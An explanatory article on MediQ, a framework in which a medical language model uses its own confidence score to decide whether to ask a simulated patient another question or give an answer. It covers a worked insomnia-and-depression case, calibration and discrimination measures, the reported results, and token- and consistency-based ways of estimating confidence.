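# Using a medical AI's confidence to decide when to ask the patient another question

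## Answering a patient now or asking another question

A person's first message to a chatbot about a health problem rarely contains everything needed for a diagnosis or a choice of treatment. A doctor would ask questions, and a language model (the kind of program behind the chatbot) can do the same. The difficulty is knowing when to stop asking and answer. One proposal uses the model's confidence, which is its estimate of how likely its current answer is to be right. At each turn, the model makes this estimate, then asks a follow-up question if it is too low or answers if it is high enough. The best-known version comes from *MEDIQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), a framework in which one program plays a doctor's assistant and another plays the patient.

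### One patient and four drugs

Li and colleagues show their prompts with one case filled in. A 40-year-old woman has had trouble falling asleep, a reduced appetite and tiredness for six weeks. The model must choose the best treatment from four drugs: diazepam, a sedative that doctors often prescribe for anxiety; zolpidem, a sleeping pill; paroxetine, an antidepressant; and trazodone, an antidepressant that also makes people sleepy.

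The case comes from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, where it is much longer. *Variational Open-Domain Question Answering* (2022) reproduces the full question and gives trazodone as the exam's answer. In MediQ, the model sees only the opening, and the simulated patient reveals other facts when the model asks about them. The opening leaves out much of the case. The woman goes to bed early but cannot sleep, and when she does sleep, she wakes early and cannot fall back asleep. She feels increasingly irritable and hopeless, and her concentration and interest in work have fallen. She is not anxious in bed and has no thoughts of suicide. She has lost 4 kg in a few weeks and drinks a glass of wine every night instead of eating dinner. She has no significant medical history and takes no medication.

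Some of these facts change the choice of drug. According to the summary of *major depressive disorder* from the American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), the diagnosis requires at least five listed symptoms within the past two weeks, and one of them must be depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure. In her first message, she reports three symptoms (sleep, appetite, tiredness) but neither of these two core ones. Her loss of interest is a core symptom and the fourth overall, her poor concentration is the fifth, and her hopelessness arguably counts as depressed mood, which would make six. Her weight loss doesn't count separately because it belongs to the same item as appetite.

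Whether she is depressed can reverse the order of the drugs. For chronic insomnia, a task force suggested zolpidem and suggested against trazodone, as I.M. Matters reported in *Treatments recommended for chronic insomnia resistant to nonmedical interventions* (2017). The task force worked for the American Academy of Sleep Medicine and, according to Psychiatric News' *AASM Releases Guideline on Pharmacologic Treatment for Insomnia* (2017), found little evidence for sedating antidepressants in that condition. (It classed its recommendations as weak, and six weeks falls short of the three months that usually make insomnia chronic, so the guideline fits her only loosely.)

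The comparison changes if the patient has depression. Wichniak, Wierzbicka and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Antidepressants on Sleep*, report that some antidepressants may disrupt sleep in the short term, while sedating ones, including trazodone, improve it rapidly. *Pharmacological modulation of hyperarousal in insomnia associated with major depressive disorder* describes sedating antidepressants as appealing because they seem to treat depression and insomnia at once, and includes disturbed appetite and trouble falling asleep among the symptoms that make them attractive. According to *Role of trazodone in treatment of major depressive disorder*, trazodone brings on sleep at doses below those that treat depression, so choosing the right drug still leaves the dose to be decided.

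The wine is a reason against zolpidem. The zolpidem label from the FDA (2016), the American drug regulator, has a section on use with other substances that depress the central nervous system, which include alcohol. According to the label text in DrugCentral, a drug database, such combinations raise the risk of impairment the next day. The text also warns that poor sleep may be the first sign of a physical or psychiatric disorder, which is probably her situation.

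A psychiatrist could still disagree with the exam's answer on whether trazodone or paroxetine is the better choice. The case against prescribing only a sleeping pill is stronger, and it depends almost entirely on facts missing from the patient's first message.

### Withholding an answer in order to ask

At each turn the model makes an *ask-or-answer decision*, either asking the patient another question or giving a final answer. It can err by giving a *premature answer*, which is a final answer given before it has sufficient information, or by *over-questioning*, which is continuing to ask after further questions have stopped improving the answer. A model can also answer correctly without sufficient information. In the sample conversation that Li and colleagues print, the model picks trazodone, the exam's correct answer, after learning only about the woman's bedtime.

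Li and colleagues use *abstention* to describe a model temporarily withholding its answer while it asks another question. Elsewhere the word usually means something more final. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, defines it as refusing to answer a query, for reasons that include an incomplete question, too little confidence in the response, and a conflict with human values such as safety or privacy. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests models on questions they should not answer directly. Its grading instructions count both "I don't know" and a reply that points out what is wrong with the question as abstention.

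In a consultation, the narrower sense of abstention is the useful one, where the model withholds its answer so that it can ask a question. If it asks the woman whether she still enjoys the things she used to enjoy, it has abstained and the consultation continues, whereas telling her that it cannot discuss medication is a refusal to help. Wen and colleagues describe a middle case, partial abstention, in which the model says it cannot be sure and then guesses anyway. That may be honest, but it doesn't fill the gaps in her history.

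### The confidence trigger

*Confidence* here means a number or rating that a designer treats as the model's estimate of how likely its current answer is to be correct. A model can print such a number without calculating a probability. One prompt in *MEDIQ* asks for the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model will pick the correct option, and the sample reply for the woman with poor sleep is 0.7.

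A *confidence trigger* turns that number into a decision. Write $c_t$ for the confidence at turn $t$ and $\tau$ for a threshold that the designer fixes:

- if $c_t < \tau$, ask another question;
- if $c_t \geq \tau$, give the final answer.

A model with a confidence of 0.7 based on three symptoms will ask the patient another question if the threshold is 0.8, but will prescribe if the threshold is 0.6.

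A confidence trigger is simpler than the general abstention scheme that Wen and colleagues propose. Their scheme has one score for how well anyone could answer the question as it stands, another for the model's confidence in its response, and a third function for human values. The designer decides how to combine them. A confidence trigger has no separate score for the question, so if the woman's message gives too little information to answer, that can affect the decision only by lowering the model's confidence in a drug.

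### Calibration and discrimination

A score that drives such a rule can be good or bad in two separate ways. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Suppose a model answers ten patients, attaches 90% confidence to every answer, and gets six right. It is badly calibrated, overconfident by 30 percentage points. Formally, a calibrated model satisfies

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

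for every value of $p$ that it uses. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes a strict form of this condition, which covers the probability of every option, from a weaker form that covers only the model's top choice. For the woman, the strict form would check the probabilities of all four drugs. The weaker one checks only the drug that the model is about to recommend, and a confidence trigger needs no more than that.

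*Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. The model that gave ten answers at 90% confidence has no discrimination, because its six right answers and four wrong ones all got the same score.

Researchers usually put calibration into one number, the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) uses as its main measure. They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) writes it, with $M$ bins and $|B_m|$ of the $n$ answers in bin $m$:

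$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, whereas *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) calls for a single number that measures only calibration.

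The usual measure of discrimination is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Ranking no better than chance gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Three invented models show how much these measures can differ. Each answers ten patients and gets six right, and the bins for ECE are ten points wide.

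| How the model scores its ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% on every answer | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 95% on the six right answers, 85% on the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.0 |

The model that gives every answer 60% confidence is useless for deciding whether to ask or answer, even though it is perfectly calibrated and has the best Brier score. Any threshold above 60% makes it question all ten patients, and any other threshold makes it question none. The model that uses 95% and 85% has the worst calibration error, but a threshold of 90% would perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The designer would have to find that threshold, though. If they treated the scores as true probabilities and chose 80%, the model would give all four wrong answers without asking another question.

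So a threshold can work only if the score discriminates between right and wrong answers. If the score is also calibrated, the designer can choose the threshold directly from the acceptable error rate. For example, a doctor who will accept up to a one-in-five chance of a wrong answer when she stops asking questions can set the threshold at 80%. If the score is uncalibrated, she needs past cases with known answers to find out how often answers scored at 80% are correct.

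Expected calibration error also ignores the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence, which can trigger premature answers, from underconfidence, which can trigger unnecessary questions. It is also an average. An error of 0.05 can mean that confidence is off by five percentage points for every answer, or that it matches accuracy for nine in ten answers and is off by fifty points for the tenth. If the confidence for that tenth is just above the threshold, a low average error provides little reassurance. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* describes an alternative, maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin.

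### Four premises

The case for a confidence trigger is an argument in four steps:

1. The model's confidence tracks its chance of being right.
2. Low confidence means that patient information is missing.
3. A threshold on confidence stops the questioning at about the right time.
4. The next question will supply what is missing.

If all four claims hold, a model that asks another question when its confidence is below the threshold, and answers when it is above, should be right more often than one that answers at once, while asking only a reasonable number of questions. A model can satisfy one of these claims and fail another.

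For confidence to track the chance of being right, the score has to separate right answers from wrong ones, even with the limited histories available at the start of a consultation. Good calibration on complete exam questions does not guarantee that. AUROC normally compares answers about different patients, while a trigger depends on how the score changes for one patient from turn to turn. A score that only separated easy complaints from hard ones could have a high AUROC and still stay flat for the woman with poor sleep, from her first message to her last reply.

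The premise about missing information is probably the easiest of the four to get wrong, though it looks the most natural. The model could learn every fact in the woman's record and still divide its confidence almost evenly between paroxetine and trazodone. Its doubt would then concern pharmacology or the opinions of examiners, and nothing she could add would settle it, but the trigger would still make it ask her another question. The reverse error is also possible. A model might be 90% confident of trazodone on her first message alone, because poor sleep and poor appetite so often point to depression in exam questions. The trigger would then end the consultation before anyone had asked about her mood. The premise depends on using confidence to model whether a query is answerable at all, which Wen and colleagues, citing earlier work, note is hard to do.

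Even with a good confidence score, a model can stop asking questions at the wrong time. The same threshold applies to every patient and complaint, although missing a heart attack is far more harmful than recommending the wrong sleeping pill, and another question is harder on someone who is tired or in pain. Confidence also has to cross the threshold at a sensible point. If it starts above the threshold, the model never asks anything, and if it never gets there, the model keeps asking until some outside limit stops it.

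Deciding correctly when to ask achieves little if the question is poor. In the sample conversation, the 40-year-old woman is asked what time she usually goes to bed. She replies that she goes to bed early but cannot fall asleep, and her first message had already mentioned that she could not fall asleep. Asking whether she was still interested in her work would have revealed a fourth symptom of depression, which is also one of the two core symptoms missing from her first message.

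## How MediQ asks whenever confidence is too low

MediQ turns exam questions into consultations by hiding most of each case. Li and colleagues took their cases from MedQA and CRAFT-MD. MedQA's development and test sets each have just over 1,270 questions. CRAFT-MD has 140 skin cases, 100 from an online question bank and 40 from clinicians. They separated the patient's age, sex and chief complaint (the main reason for the visit) from the rest of each record.

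Li and colleagues call the model in the doctor's role the Expert and the simulated patient the Patient. The Expert starts with the age, sex and complaint, along with the exam question and its options. The Patient has the whole record. Li and colleagues call the interactive versions of the two collections iMedQA and iCRAFT-MD. They score an Expert on how often it picks the right option and how many questions it asks.

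### A patient that recites the record

False answers from the Patient can mislead the Expert even when the question is good, so Li and colleagues compared three versions of the Patient, all running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The plain version answers after being given only the record and the question. It sometimes replied with just "Yes", and in one printed example it said it had started insulin last week, although the record listed no medication. The second version is told to answer only from the record and to decline if the record has no answer.

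The third version, Fact-Select, breaks the record into short numbered facts, ten in the case of the woman with poor sleep. It then picks at most two that answer the question. If no fact answers the question, it replies that the patient cannot answer and tells the Expert not to ask it again.

Li and colleagues measured *factuality*, the percentage of statements in the Patient's replies that the record supports. The plain version scored 55.9, the instructed version 62.8 and Fact-Select 89.1. The three were much closer on relevance, which measures whether a reply answers the question (75.5, 78.6 and 79.9). The plain version's factuality score is probably slightly too low, because a truthful "Yes" matches no fact in the record. Human annotators compared pairs of replies to 500 questions and also preferred Fact-Select, which won 64% of its comparisons, against 36% and 37% for the other two. However,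 the annotators also had instructions to mark down bare yes-or-no replies.

All the later experiments use Fact-Select. About one in nine of its statements still lacks support in the record, so an Expert that asks ten questions will probably receive at least one unsupported statement.

### Five modules

Li and colleagues divide the Expert's work into five steps, which they call modules:

1. *Initial assessment.* The model writes one paragraph about the patient, the options and any missing facts, without choosing an option. It does this only once.
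2. *Abstention.* The model judges whether it is confident enough to answer.
3. *Question generation.* If it is not, it writes one short question. The prompt tells it to work out which facts nobody has asked about, pick the most important one, and consider what the best doctor would ask.
4. *Information integration.* An ordinary program adds the question and the reply to a log of the conversation, and the Expert returns to the abstention step.
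5. *Decision making.* Once the model is confident enough, a final prompt tells it to assume that it has sufficient information and to pick an option.

The initial assessment stays in the conversation, so the model processes it again every time it judges its confidence. For the woman with poor sleep, the sample assessment treats her symptoms as signs of depression, proposes paroxetine or trazodone, and sets the other two drugs aside. It also suggests a proper assessment for depression, but it favors that diagnosis before anyone has asked about her mood, and the model's later confidence may partly reflect this first guess.

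The modules are separate, so a researcher can replace one without changing the others. *ALFA* (2025), for example, changed only the question generator.

### How the prompts ask for confidence

Li and colleagues tried several versions of the abstention step. The last two rows of the table are additions to the numerical, binary and scale versions.

| Version | What the prompt asks the model for | When the Expert questions the patient |
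|---|---|---|
| Basic | The letter of an option if it is confident, otherwise one short question | When the model writes a question |
| Numerical | The probability, from 0 to 1, that it will pick the correct option | When the number is below a threshold |
| Binary | Yes or no: is it confident of picking the correct option? | When the model says no |
| Scale | One of five ratings, from "Very Unconfident" to "Very Confident" | When the rating is below a threshold |
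| With a written rationale | A one-sentence reason, followed by the number, the rating, or yes or no | As in the version it is added to |
| With repeated sampling | The same judgement several times | After averaging the numbers or ratings, or taking the more common of yes and no |

MediQ asks the model several times how confident it is and averages the answers. A different way to measure confidence is to check whether the model keeps choosing the same drug.

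The scale prompt defines each rating mostly in terms of evidence. "Very Confident" means that all the evidence supports one option and that there is enough of it to eliminate the others. "Somewhat Unconfident" means that the evidence supports more than one option, so the Expert needs to ask more questions. If a model follows these definitions, its rating reflects *information sufficiency* (whether the facts gathered from the patient are enough to support the answer) at least as much as its chance of being right. The numerical prompt covers only the chance of being right.

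The sample replies for the woman with poor sleep differ between versions, even though the model knows the same three symptoms each time. In the basic version, the model asks when she goes to bed. In the binary version, it answers that it is confident. It gives 0.7 in the numerical version and "Somewhat Confident" in the scale version. In the version with a rationale, it again answers that it is confident, because her symptoms suggest depression, which would call for a drug such as paroxetine or trazodone. Both drugs are among the four options, but the exam accepts only one answer. The model is confident about the kind of drug but gives no reason for choosing between the two. These are single examples that illustrate the prompts, so they don't show how often each version asks.

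Li and colleagues' conference slides list thresholds of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Their best system combined the five-point scale with a written rationale, sampled three ratings each time, and used the 90% threshold. If 90% of a five-point scale means an average of 4.5, the Expert answers only when at least two of the three ratings are "Very Confident", meaning that the evidence rules out every other option, and the other is no lower than "Somewhat Confident".

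### Results on models from 2024

Li and colleagues tested early-2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with Meta's Llama 3 at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Much stronger models have since replaced all four, so the results describe that earlier generation.

MediQ first gave each model the basic prompt, which lets it either ask a question or answer. In most cases the models asked no questions. Within each model family, the larger model asked more questions and was more accurate.

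The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that Li and colleagues report. "Opening only" means the model had to answer at once from the age, sex and complaint. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of the accuracy gap between the opening and the full record that the best trigger closed.

| Cases and model | Full record | Opening only | Basic option to ask | Best trigger | Gap closed |
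|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMedQA, Llama 3 8B | 68.1 | 52.0 | 33.0 | 45.8 | none |
| iMedQA, Llama 3 70B | 84.7 | 58.5 | 55.1 | 60.9 | 9% |
| iMedQA, GPT-3.5 | 55.8 | 45.6 | 42.2 | 50.2 | 45% |
| iMedQA, GPT-4 | 79.7 | 54.5 | 55.4 | 66.1 | 46% |
| iCRAFT-MD, Llama 3 8B | 76.4 | 51.4 | 42.9 | 50.0 | none |
| iCRAFT-MD, Llama 3 70B | 82.1 | 60.7 | 62.1 | 72.1 | 53% |
| iCRAFT-MD, GPT-3.5 | 82.1 | 53.6 | 45.0 | 59.3 | 20% |
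| iCRAFT-MD, GPT-4 | 91.4 | 67.9 | 73.6 | 84.3 | 70% |

In five of the eight rows, the option to ask made the model less accurate than answering at once. Li and colleagues put the average relative drop at 11.3%. The rows above give about 9%, or about 5% without the smallest model's result on iMedQA. GPT-4, the strongest of the four models overall, did slightly better on both sets when it could ask, although the gains are within or close to the margin of error. So simply offering the chance to ask made the weaker models less accurate, but it is doubtful that it did the same to GPT-4.

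With the best trigger, asking questions led to higher accuracy than answering at once in six of the eight rows. The other two rows are both for Llama 3 8B, which was more accurate when it answered at once. On iCRAFT-MD, the best trigger also lowered the accuracy of the older Llama 2 models, from 45.7% with the basic prompt to 38.6% for the 13-billion-parameter model and from 45.7% to 42.1% for the 70-billion-parameter model.

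iCRAFT-MD is a small set of skin cases, so each accuracy measured on it has a standard error of about three or four percentage points. As a check, Li and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 on the cases five times. In every run, the best trigger was the most accurate, followed by answering at once and then the basic prompt, so the order is probably real even if the size of the gain is uncertain.

The full-record column shows the most that questions can achieve. GPT-3.5 got 54% of iMedQA cases wrong with only the opening and 44% wrong with the full record. Missing information therefore explains only about ten points of its errors, and even a perfect interview would not fix the rest. A well-calibrated GPT-3.5 would have had low confidence in many cases where the patient had nothing useful to add, which weakens the second premise of the confidence trigger, that low confidence means patient information is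 missing. GPT-4 got 45% wrong with only the opening, and missing information explains 25 of those 45 points, so low confidence was a better reason for it to ask.

The gains also differed by specialty. In ophthalmology, accuracy rose from 18.2% to 45.5% with interaction, but two and then five right answers out of eleven would give the same percentages. On questions from the later, more clinical stages of the American licensing exam, accuracy rose from 43.4% to 48.3%. Li and colleagues found that interaction sometimes confused the model in family medicine and psychiatry, the two specialties where a woman whose poor sleep may be depression could fall.

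### Which gain to quote

The gains that Li and colleagues put in their abstract and text are relative, and they don't follow exactly from the published accuracies. They report that the best trigger beat the basic option to ask by 22.3% (22.2% in the slides) and answering at once by 12.1%. For GPT-3.5 on iMedQA, the model and cases on which they developed the method, the accuracies give

$$\frac{50.2 - 42.2}{42.2} = 19.0\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{50.2 - 45.6}{45.6} = 10.1\%.$$

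Adding the skin cases doesn't produce 22.3% either. Pooling all of GPT-3.5's cases gives 20.3%, and averaging its relative gains on the two sets gives 25.4%. The text also says the best system closes 51.2% of the accuracy gap between having only the opening and having the full record, but calculating this from the accuracies gives 45%.

My best guess is that the discrepancy comes from different runs or different parts of MedQA, since Li and colleagues used the development set to improve their abstention methods. It is small and doesn't change any conclusion. The accuracies are safer to use because they come with margins of error. By that measure, the gain is 8.0 percentage points over the basic prompt and 4.6 over answering at once. The second gain matters more to a designer, because a model that never asks is a real alternative and much of the larger gain only undoes the damage the basic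 prompt did.

### Raising the threshold

To choose the thresholds, Li and colleagues tried a range of values on iMedQA and reported the best result for each version. Higher thresholds led to longer conversations. Accuracy also rose at first, but then levelled off while the number of questions kept growing. They suggest that by then many of the questions were irrelevant or repeated.

Prompts that asked for confidence as a number, a binary choice or a rating on a scale performed about equally well on their own. Adding a written rationale improved all three. Repeated sampling tended to help when combined with a rationale, but reduced accuracy without one.

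Accuracy could rise with the threshold even if the confidence score were noise, because a higher threshold makes the Expert ask more questions and so gather more facts. The rise therefore doesn't show that confidence is a good guide to when to stop. A fairer comparison, which Li and colleagues included, is with a rule that ignores confidence and asks every patient the same number of questions. Accuracy under that rule also improved at first as conversations got longer, but fell when there were too many questions. Li and colleagues also found that accuracy varied between triggers, and concluded that some estimate confidence better than others.

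This is the study's best evidence that confidence helps decide *when* to ask. A fixed rule gives easy cases as many questions as hard ones, while a confidence trigger can end the questioning sooner for easy cases. But the reported advantage appears in long conversations, where extra questions do harm for a separate reason.

### Questions that made the answers worse

Asking the patient for more facts lowered accuracy, which is odd because the model could have ignored the replies. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined GPT-3.5's conversations under the basic prompt. Many of its questions had no answer in the record. Many were repeats, although it had been instructed not to repeat any, and it was most likely to repeat a question when the record didn't contain the answer.

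They then edited the logs and had the model answer again. Removing either the unanswerable questions or the repeated ones raised accuracy by 2 percentage points. Removing both did no better, probably because they were largely the same questions.

The format of the log also mattered. Li and colleagues suspected that models handle dialogue less well because they learn mostly from documents. They rewrote each conversation as a paragraph that kept the patient's replies and dropped the Expert's questions. If the patient could not answer, they wrote that the information was unavailable. With the repeats removed and the rest rewritten this way, accuracy was 47.9%, which is 5.7 points above the basic prompt and 2.3 points above answering at once.

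So GPT-3.5 had already obtained useful facts under the basic prompt but failed to use them. Editing the log raised accuracy by 5.7 points over the basic prompt without changing any decision about when to ask, while the best trigger raised it by 8.0. The published accuracies don't show whether the two gains overlap or add up. Still, a designer with a model like GPT-3.5 should probably edit the log before working on the confidence score. The editing needs no hidden knowledge, because the Patient reports when it cannot answer.

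### Better timing or better questions

Written rationales gave the most consistent improvement. Li and colleagues report that the rationales made the model's confidence lower and more accurate, reducing expected calibration error from 2.9 to 2.1. They take this as a sign that better confidence estimates lead to better Experts.

Those two figures are hard to interpret because they have no unit. If they are percentage points, GPT-3.5's confidence was off by only two or three points on average, which would leave almost nothing to improve. If they are steps on the five-point scale, it was off by at least half the range. A third possibility is that someone subtracted accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1, from a rating that runs from 1 to 5. An average rating of 3.4 and an accuracy of 0.5 would then give 2.9, and a lower figure might mean only that the ratings were lower. The fall from 2.9 to 2.1 is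 therefore weak evidence about calibration, and neither figure can safely be compared with calibration errors from other studies.

The question generator can normally read the output of the abstention step, including the reason for the model's doubt. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues hid this output, so every version wrote its questions in the same way and differed only in when it stopped asking. Rationales then gave no advantage in deciding when to ask. When the question generator could read the output again, accuracy improved significantly, and it improved more with rationales and repeated sampling. Li and colleagues conclude that rationales help by producing better questions.

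In an example from MediQ, the abstention step produces a note that the patient has listed current medications but has not mentioned liver disease or allergies, along with a confidence rating of "Somewhat Unconfident". The question generator takes this as input and asks about yellowing skin or eyes, abdominal pain and dark urine, which might indicate a liver problem. The rating only determines that the Expert asks another question. The topic comes from the note about liver disease, which would be just as useful if the model had written it without a rating.

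This weakens the claim that better confidence caused the gain. If it had, the rationales should have helped even when the question generator couldn't read them, because the confidence scores still determined when to stop. Better calibration also might not improve the timing, because Li and colleagues chose each threshold by trying several and keeping the best. This already corrects for ratings that are consistently too high, though not for poor discrimination.

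The overall comparison between the basic prompt and the best trigger doesn't isolate the effect of confidence either. Besides an explicit rating and a threshold, the best system has a separate and much more detailed prompt for writing questions, a written reason that guides those questions, and three samples for each rating. It also asks more questions. Any of these could account for part of the 8.0-point difference. In their slides, Li and colleagues credit both better abstention and better questions, which is a fair summary of the whole system. A controlled comparison supports the claim about better questions, but the evidence for better confidence is mostly that the system containing it did well.

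A cleaner test would keep the question generator and log format the same, and compare a confidence trigger with a fixed number of questions at the same average conversation length. If the trigger led to better results, the improvement would have to come from questioning the right patients further. The comparison with the fixed rule comes close to this test and suggests that confidence helps with timing, at least by keeping some conversations from going on too long. It doesn't show that better calibration improved the timing.

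### Multiple choice, a cooperative patient and a tuned threshold

The Expert sees the possible answers before it asks anything. For the woman with poor sleep, it only has to choose between four drugs, whereas a doctor would first have to think of them and could also recommend therapy or further tests. The options also make guessing easier. With no facts about the patient, GPT-3.5 got 36.7% of iMedQA right, well above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Always choosing the option that the model considered most common would have got 33.7% right.

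Stronger models depend even less on the patient's answers. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, from the Zitnik Lab at Harvard Medical School, reports that a 30-billion-parameter model answers roughly 60–70% of MediQ cases correctly from the initial information alone. A high final score is therefore poor evidence that a model asked for what it needed, because it may have guessed well from that information and then asked a few questions that made no difference.

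The simulated Patient is easier to interview than most people because it doesn't forget, get embarrassed, ramble or tire of questions. It can also answer questions that a real patient couldn't. One case in the slides is a pregnant woman with anaemia, whose record includes her red blood cell count and the average volume of her red cells. The Expert can get these results immediately by asking, while a clinic would have to take blood and wait. But the Patient can answer only from what the exam's writer put in the record, which makes it harder to interview in some cases. A sensible question about family history may get no answer because the writer left that information out, and the Expert may then repeat the question.

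Li and colleagues chose the 90% threshold, the highest of the four they list, because it did best on iMedQA. Picking the best of several settings and reporting its score on the same kind of case tends to overstate how well it works. The skin cases are a partial check, since Li and colleagues developed the method on iMedQA. On the skin cases, the best trigger still raised GPT-4's score from 67.9% to 84.3%. But those cases are also multiple choice and use the same simulated Patient, which extra questions don't burden. A clinic using such a trigger would have to choose its own threshold from real consultations.

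## How confidence is read from a language model

MediQ asks the model to state its confidence, which is called a verbalised score. A designer can also calculate a score from the probabilities behind the model's text (token-level) or from how often its repeated answers agree (consistency-level). *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 methods on diagnosis, of which four were verbalised, ten token-level and thirteen consistency-level. Nearly all such methods score a particular answer, so the model has to draft a diagnosis at every turn, even if the system then discards it and asks another question.

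### Token-level confidence

A language model writes in pieces called tokens, which can be whole words or fragments of words. Before writing each one, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Write $p_l$ for the probability of the $l$-th token in an answer of $L$ tokens, given the patient's information and the tokens already written. There are several ways to combine these into one score:

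$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p_l \qquad \text{product} = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p_l \qquad \text{perplexity} = \exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\ln p_l\Bigr)$$

Averaging the probabilities a model gives to each token in its answer produces what Ren and colleagues call average sequence probability. Multiplying them gives the probability of that exact answer. Perplexity is 1 when the model is certain of every token and rises as it becomes less certain, so a system that uses perplexity would ask the patient another question when the score is *high*.

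Ren and colleagues show how averaging confidence across tokens can mislead. In their example, a model wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", which is poisoning by drugs that block the chemical messenger acetylcholine. The model wrote the name as five tokens ("Ant", "ich", "olin", "ergic" and "toxicity"). Its confidence in the first token was very low, but once it had written "Ant", the other four were close to certain, which raised the average to 0.754.

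Some invented probabilities make the arithmetic visible. If "Ant" had a probability of 0.05 and each later token 0.93, then

$$\text{average} = \frac{0.05 + 4 \times 0.93}{5} = 0.754, \qquad \text{product} = 0.05 \times 0.93^4 \approx 0.037, \qquad \text{perplexity} \approx 1.93.$$

A perplexity of 1.93 corresponds to a typical token probability of its reciprocal, 0.52. The same five token probabilities therefore give a confidence of 75%, 52% or 4%, depending on how the designer combines them. With a threshold of 70%, the system would end the consultation if it used the average (75%) and continue if it used either of the other two scores. The first token has little effect on the average, which would still be about 0.8 if that token's probability were almost zero and the other four tokens were certain.

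The product avoids this problem, but it shrinks with every extra token, so a disease with a long name scores lower than "flu" even if the model has no more doubt about it. The product also depends on wording. A model can be unsure whether to write "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital" without having any doubt about the capital (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023, *Semantic Uncertainty*). Perplexity corrects for length, a kind of correction that Kuhn and colleagues say works in practice but has little theoretical justification.

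Confidence is easier to read on exam questions with lettered options, because a single token gives the answer. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) used the probability of that letter as the confidence score in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. For the woman with poor sleep, the score would be the probability of the letter beside trazodone, which only measures how trazodone compares with the three other drugs on the list. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that accuracy and calibration both got worse when they replaced the last option in exam questions with "none of the above".

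Training can distort the probabilities too. Kadavath and colleagues' models looked badly calibrated after training on human feedback, which rewards the replies people prefer. They attribute this to the model concentrating its probability on the behaviour that earned the most reward. Raising a setting called temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities, largely fixed the calibration. With two options, it would turn 95% into about 76%. This change can't alter which of two such answers has the higher confidence, so it improves calibration but not discrimination. They also warn that heavier training might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't undo.

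What a token-level score measures, then, is how predictable the text was to this particular model. Predictable text is often true, which is why the score can still be useful. But a doctor choosing whether to order a test wants the *pre-test probability*, the chance that this patient has the disease given what is known so far. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, put the difference in their subtitle: next-word probability is not pre-test probability. (Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, object that Gao and colleagues tested only a few models, now outdated. The distinction doesn't depend on the model, though.)

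### Consistency-level confidence

Another approach is to give the model the same information several times and compare its answers. If $n_a$ of $K$ replies give answer $a$, the simplest score is the share of the most frequent answer:

$$C = \max_a \frac{n_a}{K}$$

Suppose a patient reports a fever and aching muscles, and the model replies "influenza" five times, "flu" four times and "pneumonia" once. Counting exact wordings gives "influenza" a share of 50%, which is too low because nine of the ten replies name that disease.

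*Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced, groups replies by meaning before measuring how much they vary. A smaller language model compares the replies in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The probabilities of the replies in a group $c$ add up to $p(c)$, and the score is

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c).$$

Semantic entropy is zero when every reply means the same thing and grows as the probability spreads over more meanings, so a high score, as with perplexity, indicates low confidence. If we use each answer's share of the ten replies as its probability, the entropy is 0.94 when "influenza" and "flu" count as different answers and 0.33 when they count as one.

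The original method calculates the probability of each reply from the probabilities of its tokens. Testoni and Calixto used a simpler version that needs only the text of the replies. Their questions had four answer options, so they grouped ten replies by the option chosen and calculated the entropy from the number of replies in each group.

Grouping free-text replies is harder, and the rule that two replies belong together only if each implies the other is strict for medicine. "Low-dose trazodone" implies "trazodone", but "trazodone" doesn't imply a low dose, so the rule should put them in different groups. This is correct if the question is about the dose, but misleading if it is only about the drug. Kuhn and colleagues checked the grouping against 300 hand-labelled answers and found it 92.7% accurate on one set of general, non-medical questions and 95.5% accurate on another.

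The scores also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. At zero, the model gives nearly the same answer each time, so the share of matching answers is 100% for every patient. Testoni and Calixto used 0.6 and found that raising it to 1.0 barely changed how their models ranked, although one model became less accurate and less well calibrated.

Ren and colleagues illustrate how this can fail with a patient who reports only a fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, and they argue that a good model should give each answer about equally often, which would produce a low score. Instead, the model keeps giving "flu". They attribute this to overfitting to common conditions, because flu appears so often in the training data that the model outputs it in place of the alternatives.

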